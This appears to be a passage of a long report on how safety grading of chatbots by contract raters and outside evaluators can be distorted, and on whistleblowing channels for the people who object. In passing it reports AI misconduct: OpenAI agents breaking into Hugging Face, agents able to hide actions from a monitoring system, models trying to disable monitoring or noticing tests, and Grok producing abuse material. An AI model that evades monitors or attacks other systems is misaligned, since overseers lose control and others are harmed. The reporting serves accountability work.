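Suppose a rater answers 100 gold questions in a month, and in five of them the chatbot responds to a harmful remark by changing the subject and the preset answer is "safe". A rater who thinks those responses are unsafe, and gets everything else right, scores 95%. That rater fails at a vendor that requires 97%, the accuracy rate one GlobalLogic worker reported. The easiest way to keep the job is to start marking such responses safe, and a rater who can't tell gold questions from ordinary ones will have to do this on both. The project's working definition of "unsafe" has then changed, though nobody has issued a new guideline or asked anyone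 to alter a grade.

This argument is based on incentives. None of the workers in the press reports and survey described earlier said they had marked a dangerous answer safe to protect a gold score. A wrong gold answer has the same effect whether a dishonest manager set it or a well-meaning expert wrote it in haste. It affects every rater on the project and makes them agree with one another more, which the vendor may take as a sign of quality. It would help to let raters contest gold answers and to review any gold question that many otherwise accurate raters get "wrong".

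Some projects score raters by how often they agree with a colleague, which is a poor measure when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose two raters grade the same 100 responses. They both flag the same 4 as unsafe, each flags another 4 that the other passes, and they both pass the remaining 88. They agree on 92 of the 100 responses, but on only 4 of the 12 that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

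kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Each rater flags 8% of the responses and passes 92%. If they chose which ones to flag at random, they would both flag a response 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time and both pass it 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 85.28%. Their observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

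If one of the two raters were replaced by someone who passes everything without reading it, they would still agree on the 92 responses that the other rater passed. Raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0. A vendor that pays or dismisses people based on raw agreement cannot tell a careful rater from someone who never flags anything. Worse, a careful rater who is unsure about a response will usually score better by passing it, because most colleagues pass most responses.

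Kappa measures whether raters agree, not whether they are right. Two raters who have both learned a wrong gold answer will have a high kappa. A modest kappa is not proof of bad work either. Jafari and colleagues note that trials of a standard psychiatric manual found kappas from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. A manager who cites low agreement as a reason to overrule the raters may have identified a real problem, but low agreement alone doesn't show that the "unsafe" grades are the wrong ones.

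### The example case: 14 of 62 grades

In a hypothetical case, a vendor's raters grade 1,000 responses from a new model, which the developer will launch only if no more than 5% are unsafe. Sixty of the responses (6%) are actually unsafe, so the model should fail. The raters are competent, but they miss 20% of the unsafe responses, catching 48, and wrongly flag 1.5% of the 940 safe ones, or about 14. They flag 62 responses in total (6.2%), so the model fails.

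Suppose an expert then reviews the 62 flagged responses without error and marks the 14 false alarms as safe. That leaves 48 flagged responses, or 4.8%, so the model passes.

Or suppose nobody reviews the grades. A manager wants the model to pass, and a team lead tells a rater to change 14 of the 62 "unsafe" grades to "safe" by the evening. The rater picks 14 and changes them. That also leaves 48 "unsafe" grades, or 4.8%, and the model passes.

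| What happens after the first grading | Recorded as unsafe | Recorded rate | Unsafe responses recorded as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 6.2% | 12 |
| Accurate review of the 62 flagged responses only | 48 | 4.8% | 12 |
| 14 flagged grades changed at random, on orders | 48 | 4.8% | about 23 |
| Accurate review of all 1,000 responses | 60 | 6.0% | 0 |

Someone who sees only the 4.8% cannot tell the second row from the third, but the difference matters to users. Since 48 of the 62 flagged responses really are unsafe, a random choice of 14 will include about 11 real failures, possibly the worst ones, that the developer's engineers could have studied and fixed. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to pass/fail rates and ignore severity. On such a test, wrongly passing a suicide method affects the score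 no more than wrongly passing a crude insult.

In the honest review, the expert made 14 changes, all of them correct, yet the overall rate moved further from the true 6%. The raters' original 6.2% had been close because their 14 false alarms roughly cancelled out their 12 misses. The expert removed the false alarms but left the misses, so the new rate was too low.

If *p* is the true share of unsafe responses, *s* the share of them that raters catch, and *f* the share of safe responses they wrongly flag, the recorded rate is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. A perfect review of only the flagged responses removes the second term and leaves *ps*, which can never exceed the true rate. If raters catch 80% of unsafe responses, a model with a true rate as high as 6.25% will then meet the 5% limit. The developer has in effect loosened its launch limit by a quarter, possibly without anyone noticing.

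A bigger test would not fix this. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for software developers, recommends using more questions even if automated grading makes each grade slightly less reliable. This is sensible when the errors are random, because they tend to average out. But the same raters and the same one-sided review would still give 4.8% with 10,000 responses.

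Changing 14 grades in 1,000 can move a score by as much as the gap between two generations of a model. Anthropic reports that when users' requests involved clear risk, such as asking for methods of self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%, a difference of 14 grades per 1,000 requests. There is no sign that anyone altered these results, but a developer making such a comparison must review both models' grades in the same way.

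### The developer's case for revising grades

Developers have good reasons to overrule raters, because some raters are rushed, some misread the instructions, and a few cheat. A developer that never revised grades would preserve these errors. In the example case, 14 harmless responses would stay on record as dangerous, and engineers who trained the model to avoid them would make it less useful. Anthropic treats both overrefusal and harmful compliance as failures and asks researchers to measure both.

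Unrevised grades can also cause a model to fail when it should pass. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 responses were unsafe, and the raters caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 3% of the safe ones. They would flag about 61 responses, or 6.1%, so a model with a true rate of 4% would fail a 5% limit. A manager who suspected this would be right to order a review.

It is also reasonable to start with the 62 flagged responses. Engineers need to look at the failures anyway, and having an expert check all 938 passes would take about 15 times as much work. Reviewing only the flagged responses is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, since many people would do it without thinking about the effect on the total.

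But checking a sample of the passes costs little. In the example, an expert who reviewed a random 200 of the 938 passes would find, on average, two or three of the 12 missed failures, with only about a 1 in 18 chance of finding none. Each failure found would represent almost five in the full set, so even one, added to the 48 confirmed failures, would raise the estimate to about 5.3%, above the limit. An estimate based on one or two failures is rough, so it would be sensible to review more passes before deciding. A developer that can pay to review 62 flagged grades can usually afford this too. If a manager rejects the idea after someone has explained the problem, it becomes harder to believe that the aim was accuracy.

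### Records that distinguish the two

The most useful record keeps the original grade alongside the new one, with the name of the person who changed it, the time, and the reason for changing that particular response's grade. If the platform overwrites the old grade, nobody can later work out what happened. In an honest review, the reasons will differ between responses and refer to the guidelines, and another expert can check them. Fourteen changes with no reason, or with the same sentence pasted each time, would need explaining.

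The wording of the instruction matters too. A reviewer who hasn't looked at the responses can't know how many grades are wrong. "Recheck the 62" is a normal request, but "change 14 of them", with the choice left to the rater, means that someone chose the number before checking the responses. In the example, 12 changes would have brought the rate down to exactly 5%, so 14 is slightly more than enough to pass. But a list of 14 specific responses to change could come from an honest adjudication that the rater never saw, and a rater who received it would be wrong to assume falsification.

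It also helps to know whether the rule came before the result. If the guideline under which the 14 responses count as safe dates from before the grading, the raters may have missed it. If someone wrote it on the afternoon after the model failed, that is suspicious but not conclusive, because some gaps in a guideline only become visible once raters try to use it. It also matters whether the project applied the new rule to all 1,000 responses, and whether it would have made the change if the model had passed. Outsiders can't check these things for the guideline changes that workers reported at GlobalLogic, because they don't have the dated scores.

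Sometimes a project has no clear rule to check a changed grade against. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, reviewed more than 400 AI benchmarks and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they were trying to measure. If a project has never defined "unsafe", a manager can defend almost any change as a matter of interpretation. One of Anthropic's November recommendations is that developers define what they are measuring before they test. This is good method, and a dated definition also gives a later investigator something to compare the changes with.

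Anthropic also asks developers to report statistical uncertainty and to document how they set up a test. In the example case, a developer following that advice would report 4.8% give or take about 1.3 percentage points, so readers could see that the true rate might well be above the limit. That margin accounts only for chance in which 1,000 responses were tested, not for the 12 failures the raters missed, so readers would also need to know that nobody had reviewed the passing grades. The recommendations that Business Standard and Ryan describe cover designing, running and reporting tests, but include no rule on who may overrule a rater or how a project should record the change.

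Companies sometimes publish this kind of record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a dated changelog. In one entry, the company says that it replaced a chart of reasoning test scores because the chart showed results from the wrong set of questions, and that an earlier version misdescribed which of the test's questions the model had trained on. The change corrected a mistake in a capability score that readers had already seen. A project could keep the same sort of log for safety grades before publication, even if only an auditor read it.

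The rater in the example case would have little evidence beyond the lead's message and that day's guidelines, but could still ask in writing which guideline each of the 14 grades had broken. A lead passing on an honest review should be able to find out. If the lead didn't answer, that would not prove falsification, because team leads also receive instructions without reasons, but the rater would have a record of a specific, unanswered question.

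## Where can a contract worker raise an objection, and what happens next?

A contract worker who objects to a grade can go to the project lead, the vendor's management, the developer's hotline or a government agency, and can talk to a lawyer at any point. OpenAI and Google have both said that contract workers may use their hotlines. But reporting a problem doesn't guarantee more work, and a worker who loses the project afterwards may never find out why.

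### From the project lead to the developer

The rater in the example case would normally start by asking the team lead which guideline each of the 14 grades broke. If the lead won't answer, the rater can ask the vendor's management or human resources department.

Workers who raised objections have had little success. Support sent the suspended Outlier worker what looked like a template reply, and the Accenture project ended for its US team after a writer complained. None of the accounts described earlier includes a vendor investigating whether a safety grade was right. It is unclear what the main vendors' whistleblowing policies promise, or whether they cover independent contractors, so a rater would have to check the contract or handbook for an ethics hotline.

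In its supplier code, Google expects vendors to keep workplaces free of retaliation for all workers, including temporary ones, and it may suspend or drop a vendor that falls short. Dropping the vendor would be unlikely to help a rater who reported retaliation, and it could leave every colleague without work too. The union expected Google's cancellation of Appen's contracts, whatever the reason for it, to affect at least 2,000 workers.

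OpenAI has published the most detailed rules on who may raise a concern with the developer directly. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), issued on 12 January, covers employees, interns, the "extended workforce" and anyone else providing services to the company, which should include a vendor's raters. They can report anonymously, orally or in writing, through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI's Compliance team runs. The policy forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith or refuse to take part in misconduct, so as written it protects a rater who declines to falsify a grade, even if they report nothing.

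In a footnote, however, OpenAI asks extended workers to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". In the example case, the rater has dealt only with the vendor's team lead, so the rater would have to complain to the firm whose lead gave the order. The rater could go straight to OpenAI if the order came from someone there, but probably wouldn't know that it had.

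The rater could avoid the footnote by calling the problem an AI safety concern. OpenAI's examples of such concerns include gaps in red teaming or launch processes, and anyone covered by the policy can report one to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days, has an investigator gather documents and interview people, and normally gives an update within 30 days. By contrast, when someone reports an AI safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation.

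That is a sensible way to handle a disagreement about how dangerous a model is, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether somebody falsified 14 grades. Intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on safe testing also count as misconduct, so a rater would probably do best to report the changed grades as misconduct too.

Some contractors may not realise they can use the hotline. OpenAI (2026) describes the Integrity Line as a service for OpenAI employees on the web page that introduces the policy. However, the supplier code that OpenAI (2026) updated on 15 October applies to staffing agencies and "sub-tier suppliers", so the company's standards also cover subcontractors.

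In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. It also warned that internal policies rarely create rights a worker can enforce.

### What Google, Anthropic and Meta offer

Google (2019) said that its extended workforce can use the same helpline as employees, with an option to stay anonymous, and that a specialised team investigates reports. Google made that statement seven years ago in answer to a question about suppliers, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a complaint about a safety grade today. Google's *Policy Against Modern Slavery* requires temps, vendors and contractors to report concerns, but only about modern slavery. Google pointed to its code of conduct and internal policies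 when asked about whistleblowing for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of the safety ratings by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for employees: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic gave more detail, including who is covered, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). AIWI has since assessed a partial policy from Anthropic and thinks the policy may also cover people at evaluation organisations, but could not tell the company's legal basis for calling such reports protected.

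Anyone who uses Anthropic's services can also email the company about a safety problem. A rater could use that address to report a dangerous answer from the model, but it is not really designed for reporting a manager who gives dangerous instructions.

| Developer | May contractors use the channel? | Anonymous reports | Who looks into them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, but often after telling their own employer | Yes | Compliance, with investigators for misconduct and experts for AI safety |
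| Google | Yes, according to its 2019 statement | Yes | A "specialised team" |
| Anthropic | Described as for employees; AIWI thinks one policy may go further | Yes, for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear; no full policy was public in January 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The entry for Meta is based on AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, which named OpenAI as the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy by then. Meta may well have an internal hotline that its contractors can call, but a Covalen worker can't judge the risk of reporting from rules that only Meta's staff can read.

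### Going to a regulator or a journalist

OpenAI's policy allows people to report to an outside authority in good faith without telling the company first. Its examples include the National Labor Relations Board, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. The right agency depends on the complaint. The Appen raters' charge suited the labour board because it alleged retaliation for organising, but an agency that deals with pay and organising may have no power to decide whether a chatbot's answer about suicide was safe.

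Journalists are not on OpenAI's list of authorities. The policy treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct, and taking documents outside OpenAI's systems as theft unless the law protects it. This is a problem for a rater who wants to take proof to a newspaper, because its reporters will want to see the transcripts or at least the lead's message.

A journalist can keep a source's name secret, but the details of the story may still identify them. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen leaked information. Identifying a rater could be much easier. If only one person graded the 62 flagged responses, the vendor would know who the source was from a story that mentioned 14 changes out of 62.

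### Why offboarding is hard to contest

A rater who loses access after complaining has to establish who made the decision, whether that person knew about the complaint, and whether the complaint was the reason. The developer knows why it asked for fewer raters, the vendor knows how it chose whom to remove, and a staffing agency may know only that it has no more work to offer. Each can truthfully say that another firm made part of the decision. Google made this argument about both Appen and GlobalLogic.

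Losing a project soon after complaining is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because raters often lose projects for other reasons. Suppose a vendor removes 10% of its raters every month for ordinary reasons, and 50 raters complain over a year. About five of them would lose access within a month of complaining even if the vendor never retaliated. Those five could reasonably suspect retaliation, but they would be wrong. If 20 of the 50 lost access that soon, it would be very unlikely to be chance, but only the vendor has the complaint and removal dates needed to notice the pattern.

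Anonymous reporting helps a worker avoid retaliation, but makes it harder to prove. A manager who doesn't know who complained can't deliberately punish that person for it, so an anonymous reporter who is offboarded must first show that somebody worked out their identity. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) barred staff from trying to find out who had reported anonymously. The confidentiality section of the 2026 version says instead that the company cannot get identifying metadata from the hotline, but someone could still identify the reporter from the content of the report.

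The vendor can also cite poor performance as its reason for removing a worker. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. This is reasonable, since otherwise nobody could remove a careless rater who had once complained. But a rater who has refused to mark certain dangerous answers safe may have a low gold-question score because of those refusals, and the vendor could then use that score to justify removing them for inaccuracy.

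OpenAI says it may check 30 to 45 days after closing a retaliation case whether the person has faced further retaliation. This is a good idea for an employee who still works there, but it may be less useful to a rater whose vendor has no other project to offer. By then, the rater has probably found different work or is still looking.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Disputes between developers and their own employees are better documented. They show how companies respond when someone with more money, status and legal protection than contractors have raises a concern, but they are not evidence of what happens to contractors.

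On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, a third-party evaluator, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three handled sensitive information outside approved procedures, according to the first reports, which were relayed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

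The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes posts from 8 October in which the researchers gave their side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job", and believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

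According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Koch and his two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company was not more specific (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

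The Wall Street Journal later traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. According to The Free Press Journal's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, a September article had described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. The company suspected them of giving design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in messages set to disappear. The three deny breaking any rules.

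The leak investigation makes OpenAI's account more plausible, because a company can have a real reason to protect its designs whatever it thinks of the suspects' opinions. But the investigation does not show that any of them leaked anything. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and people use disappearing messages for privacy as well as to hide leaks.

Both sides could also be partly right. The design that OpenAI wanted to keep secret was a safety concern, so an employee who discussed it with an outside expert might breach a confidentiality rule and raise a legitimate warning in the same message. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks OpenAI's reasons were probably pretexts, and points out that the company gave each researcher a different one in simultaneous meetings at 2pm. That is suspicious, though an investigation could find a different problem with each of the three.

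In their letter, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would also help contract evaluators, who are much less likely to guess the limits correctly than someone whose job was to talk to METR.

### The xAI and Wisk lawsuits

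Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX on 9 June 2026, according to *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (Berg, 2026). Kim had been an employee of xAI and was president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety by the time he sued. In the complaint, as described in The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim claims that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directions on safety testing, rejected Kim's proposals and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to executives on safety.

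Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's claim that Ba tried to misrepresent metrics for a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit required by European rules, and that Musk had to intervene. This allegation comes closer to a falsified safety result than anything in the OpenAI dispute. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the first reports appeared. The claim remains one side's account, because no ruling or settlement has since become public and the case is apparently still pending in California state court.

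Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an air taxi that flies without a pilot on board. Briahna O'Neill, a manager in its software division, filed two internal safety reports alleging that executives had pushed engineers to cut testing of flight-critical software to avoid delaying the first flight. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) describes the tests as required by the US aviation regulator. Wisk fired O'Neill in March 2025.

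O'Neill sued Wisk and Boeing in superior court in Santa Clara, California, around the end of June 2026, alleging discrimination, retaliation and wrongful termination. The Spokesman-Review's *Wisk, Boeing’s air taxi firm, rushed software testing, ex-employee claims* reports that colleagues protested her dismissal and that court records include screenshots of their messages. Boeing declined to comment on the suit, and Wisk did not respond. This case also appears to be pending, with no public ruling or settlement.

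Wisk's aircraft made a successful first flight in December 2025, which is some evidence that the software worked but doesn't prove that the company tested it enough to carry passengers. O'Neill has more evidence than a rater would: her own written reports, the messages about the deadline, and colleagues who took her side in writing. A rater who has lost access to the vendor's platform may have only a memory of 62 transcripts. In O'Neill's case, a court can also compare the tests Wisk ran with any that a regulator required.

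### What studies have found about outcomes and silence

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them in April 2026. Six involved named whistleblowers, and in the other 16 insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside the company. AIWI found that the company changed something in each case. For example, Shane Jones's warnings about violent and sexualised output from Microsoft's image generator led to updated safety features.

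Outcomes for the six were mixed. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company where they raised concerns. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

AIWI's 22 cases do not show that whistleblowing always changes companies. AIWI chose them from a much larger set, and warnings that had no effect are less likely to become well known. It worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their versions. All six named people had worked inside the companies they criticised, so their careers are a poor guide to what would happen to a rater's.

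One of the anonymous cases did involve people doing similar work. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI reported that its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. AIWI adds that xAI filed no reports in 2024 with NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of such material. The workers' accounts do not show that xAI had seen reportable material in 2024, but they are harder to dismiss because so many people came forward. Speaking as a group also gives each worker some protection, since a company can't easily blame one person for the leak.

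Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Movchan Agency published the survey on its own blog. It is unclear how many people answered, how the agency found them or who paid for the survey, so the figure can't be generalised to the industry.

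The headline also makes the result sound more dramatic than it is. The 82% includes anyone who had kept quiet at least once about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy. Fifty-four per cent had done so more than once, and 28% only once. Someone who once let an exaggerated accuracy claim pass would be counted, even if they had regularly spoken up about safety since.

The survey may also have attracted unusually worried people. In it, 72% of respondents said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Before her dismissal, Wang guessed that the 1,386 signatories of a petition to pace AI development made up about 8% to 10% of employees at the leading AI companies. Both figures could be right, since the texts are different and signing in public takes more courage than answering a survey.

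The reasons respondents gave probably apply more to employees than to raters. Forty-two per cent feared being blacklisted, and 40% feared losing equity. A rater on $15 an hour rarely has equity, but may depend on the next batch of tasks to pay the rent. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy, and contractors who have never received the policy are unlikely to know it better.

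### Contract terms that deter reports

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left in 2024, even though he risked losing equity worth about $1.7 million to $2 million, roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

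The secrecy clause helped hide the arrangement, because anyone who signed could not warn the next person. After Kokotajlo spoke publicly and Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It dropped the criticism ban from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from theirs, except where the ban was mutual. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the equity terms, though Vox reported that he and other leaders had signed off on them.

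Only five people have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them from the old agreement, though by one estimate more than 500 signed it. OpenAI may have released the others too, since most people have no reason to announce it. But someone who isn't sure whether the agreement still applies may keep quiet even if it doesn't.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally stopped employees from warning regulators. Five US senators then wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint, so it remains an allegation. OpenAI's new contracts and published policy are improvements, and the policy now makes clear that people may go to regulators.

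Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, faced a similar dispute in autumn 2026. On 21 October, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it banned criticism forever and made no exception for protected disclosures. The same day, the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who had also resigned. She said that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that other British staff then found the clause in their own contracts.

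A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had removed the post-employment part of the clause from the terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and new hires still may not disparage the company while they work there. UK law voids terms that would stop a protected disclosure, but workers have to know this to benefit from it. One employee thought that if the ban was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

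Google's promise not to enforce the clause is useful, but a signed amendment would be better because a later manager could not drop it so easily. The disputed terms at DeepMind and OpenAI were for employees, and it isn't clear whether either company's vendors copied them into raters' contracts. Even without a lifetime ban, raters may keep quiet if they believe that their non-disclosure agreement forbids every kind of report.

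The Future of Life Institute scores companies on whether they say clearly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety reports. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. Meta's contracts may still contain an exception for safety reports, but the institute also records that the US labour board ruled earlier Meta clauses overbroad and illegal, so Meta's workers have some reason not to assume that the exception exists.

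### Where contractors can get help

AIWI runs a Contact Hub that lists lawyers who take whistleblowers' cases for free. It advises people to get legal help before they raise a concern, even internally, because what they have signed and whom they tell first can affect their protection. The Signals Network, a whistleblower support organization and partner in the hub, also recommends finding a lawyer as early as possible, including for people who plan to stay anonymous.

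AIWI addresses its advice to "insiders" at frontier AI companies. A rater who has spent two years grading a developer's chatbot through a subcontractor is arguably an insider, but neither AIWI nor The Signals Network clearly promises to take such cases. A contractor should ask about this in the first message, and say which firm pays them and which country they work in. They don't need to attach transcripts to find out.

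The Alphabet Workers Union filed the labour-board charge for the six Appen raters, which shows it will act for people Google does not employ. It is an obvious place for a Google rater in the United States to start, especially if several colleagues have the same complaint. It may be less useful to someone who works alone for another developer or in another country.

Free legal help has also gone to people much better known than a typical rater. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented Kokotajlo and other current and former AI company employees in 2024 when they published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Lessig approached Kokotajlo after the press coverage, but a little-known rater will probably have to approach a lawyer themselves.

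Sometimes the rater also needs technical advice on whether a changed grade is wrong or whether the changes could affect the final result. Showing an outside expert the transcripts could breach the contract, so it is safer to ask a lawyer first what the rater may share. Even without the responses or the developer's name, an expert could say a lot about a hypothetical test in which raters flag 62 of 1,000 responses and a manager reverses 14 of those flags.

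## Can an outside evaluator report a result the developer dislikes?

Outside evaluators can report results a developer dislikes, and some have. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, announced that they had found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. But the public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and under their agreement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not disclose what the company redacted from that summary.

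A third-party evaluator publishes under its own name, so a developer can't simply order it to change its grades. The developer can still decide what the evaluator tests, for how long, and what it may publish afterwards. It usually has a respectable reason for each decision, which makes improper pressure hard to recognise.

### How a developer can shape a report without touching a grade

Payment is the most obvious influence on an evaluator and perhaps the easiest to remove. OpenAI says its payments to assessors never depend on their results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that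 this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. These disclosures don't show that METR has softened a finding, but an evaluator that takes no fee is still not independent if it needs the developer's permission to work.

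Limits on access can prevent an outside evaluator from answering the most important question, which is whether the safeguards work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a known problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards). The institute could not confirm this, though it may well be true.

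What evaluators can report also depends on how much time they have. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators at first had two days on OpenAI's premises, and six in total after two further invitations. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

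If a model tries to switch off its monitoring in one test out of 2,000, an evaluator who runs 250 tests a day has a 39% chance of seeing at least one attempt in four days and a 92% chance in 20 days. An evaluator given only four days could truthfully report seeing no attempts, even though the model sometimes makes them. The developer need not have kept the testing short to hide this behavior, since it has ordinary commercial reasons to release a model quickly.

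The choice of what to test can have the same effect. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier, while a company is training the model or using it internally. An evaluator who sees only the final version can honestly give it a good report even if an earlier version attacked another company's servers.

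Some developers also review the text before publication. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. METR said this was because it had received sensitive information. That reason explains legal review better than communications review, though in many companies the same people do both jobs. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers needed its approval before publishing results obtained before a model's release.

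A reader can judge such a report more easily if the evaluator is allowed to describe the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says at the start that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR couldn't make a similar statement about the monitoring review that autumn.

Finally, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. No law obliges an American developer to hire an outside evaluator, which limits any leverage evaluators might gain from there being only a few dozen such organisations in the world. The effect on reports is hard to observe, because outsiders won't know if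 an evaluator removed a harsh sentence to protect next year's access.

An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it would learn little without much more work. Refusing protects an evaluator from putting its name to a weak result, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from releasing the model.

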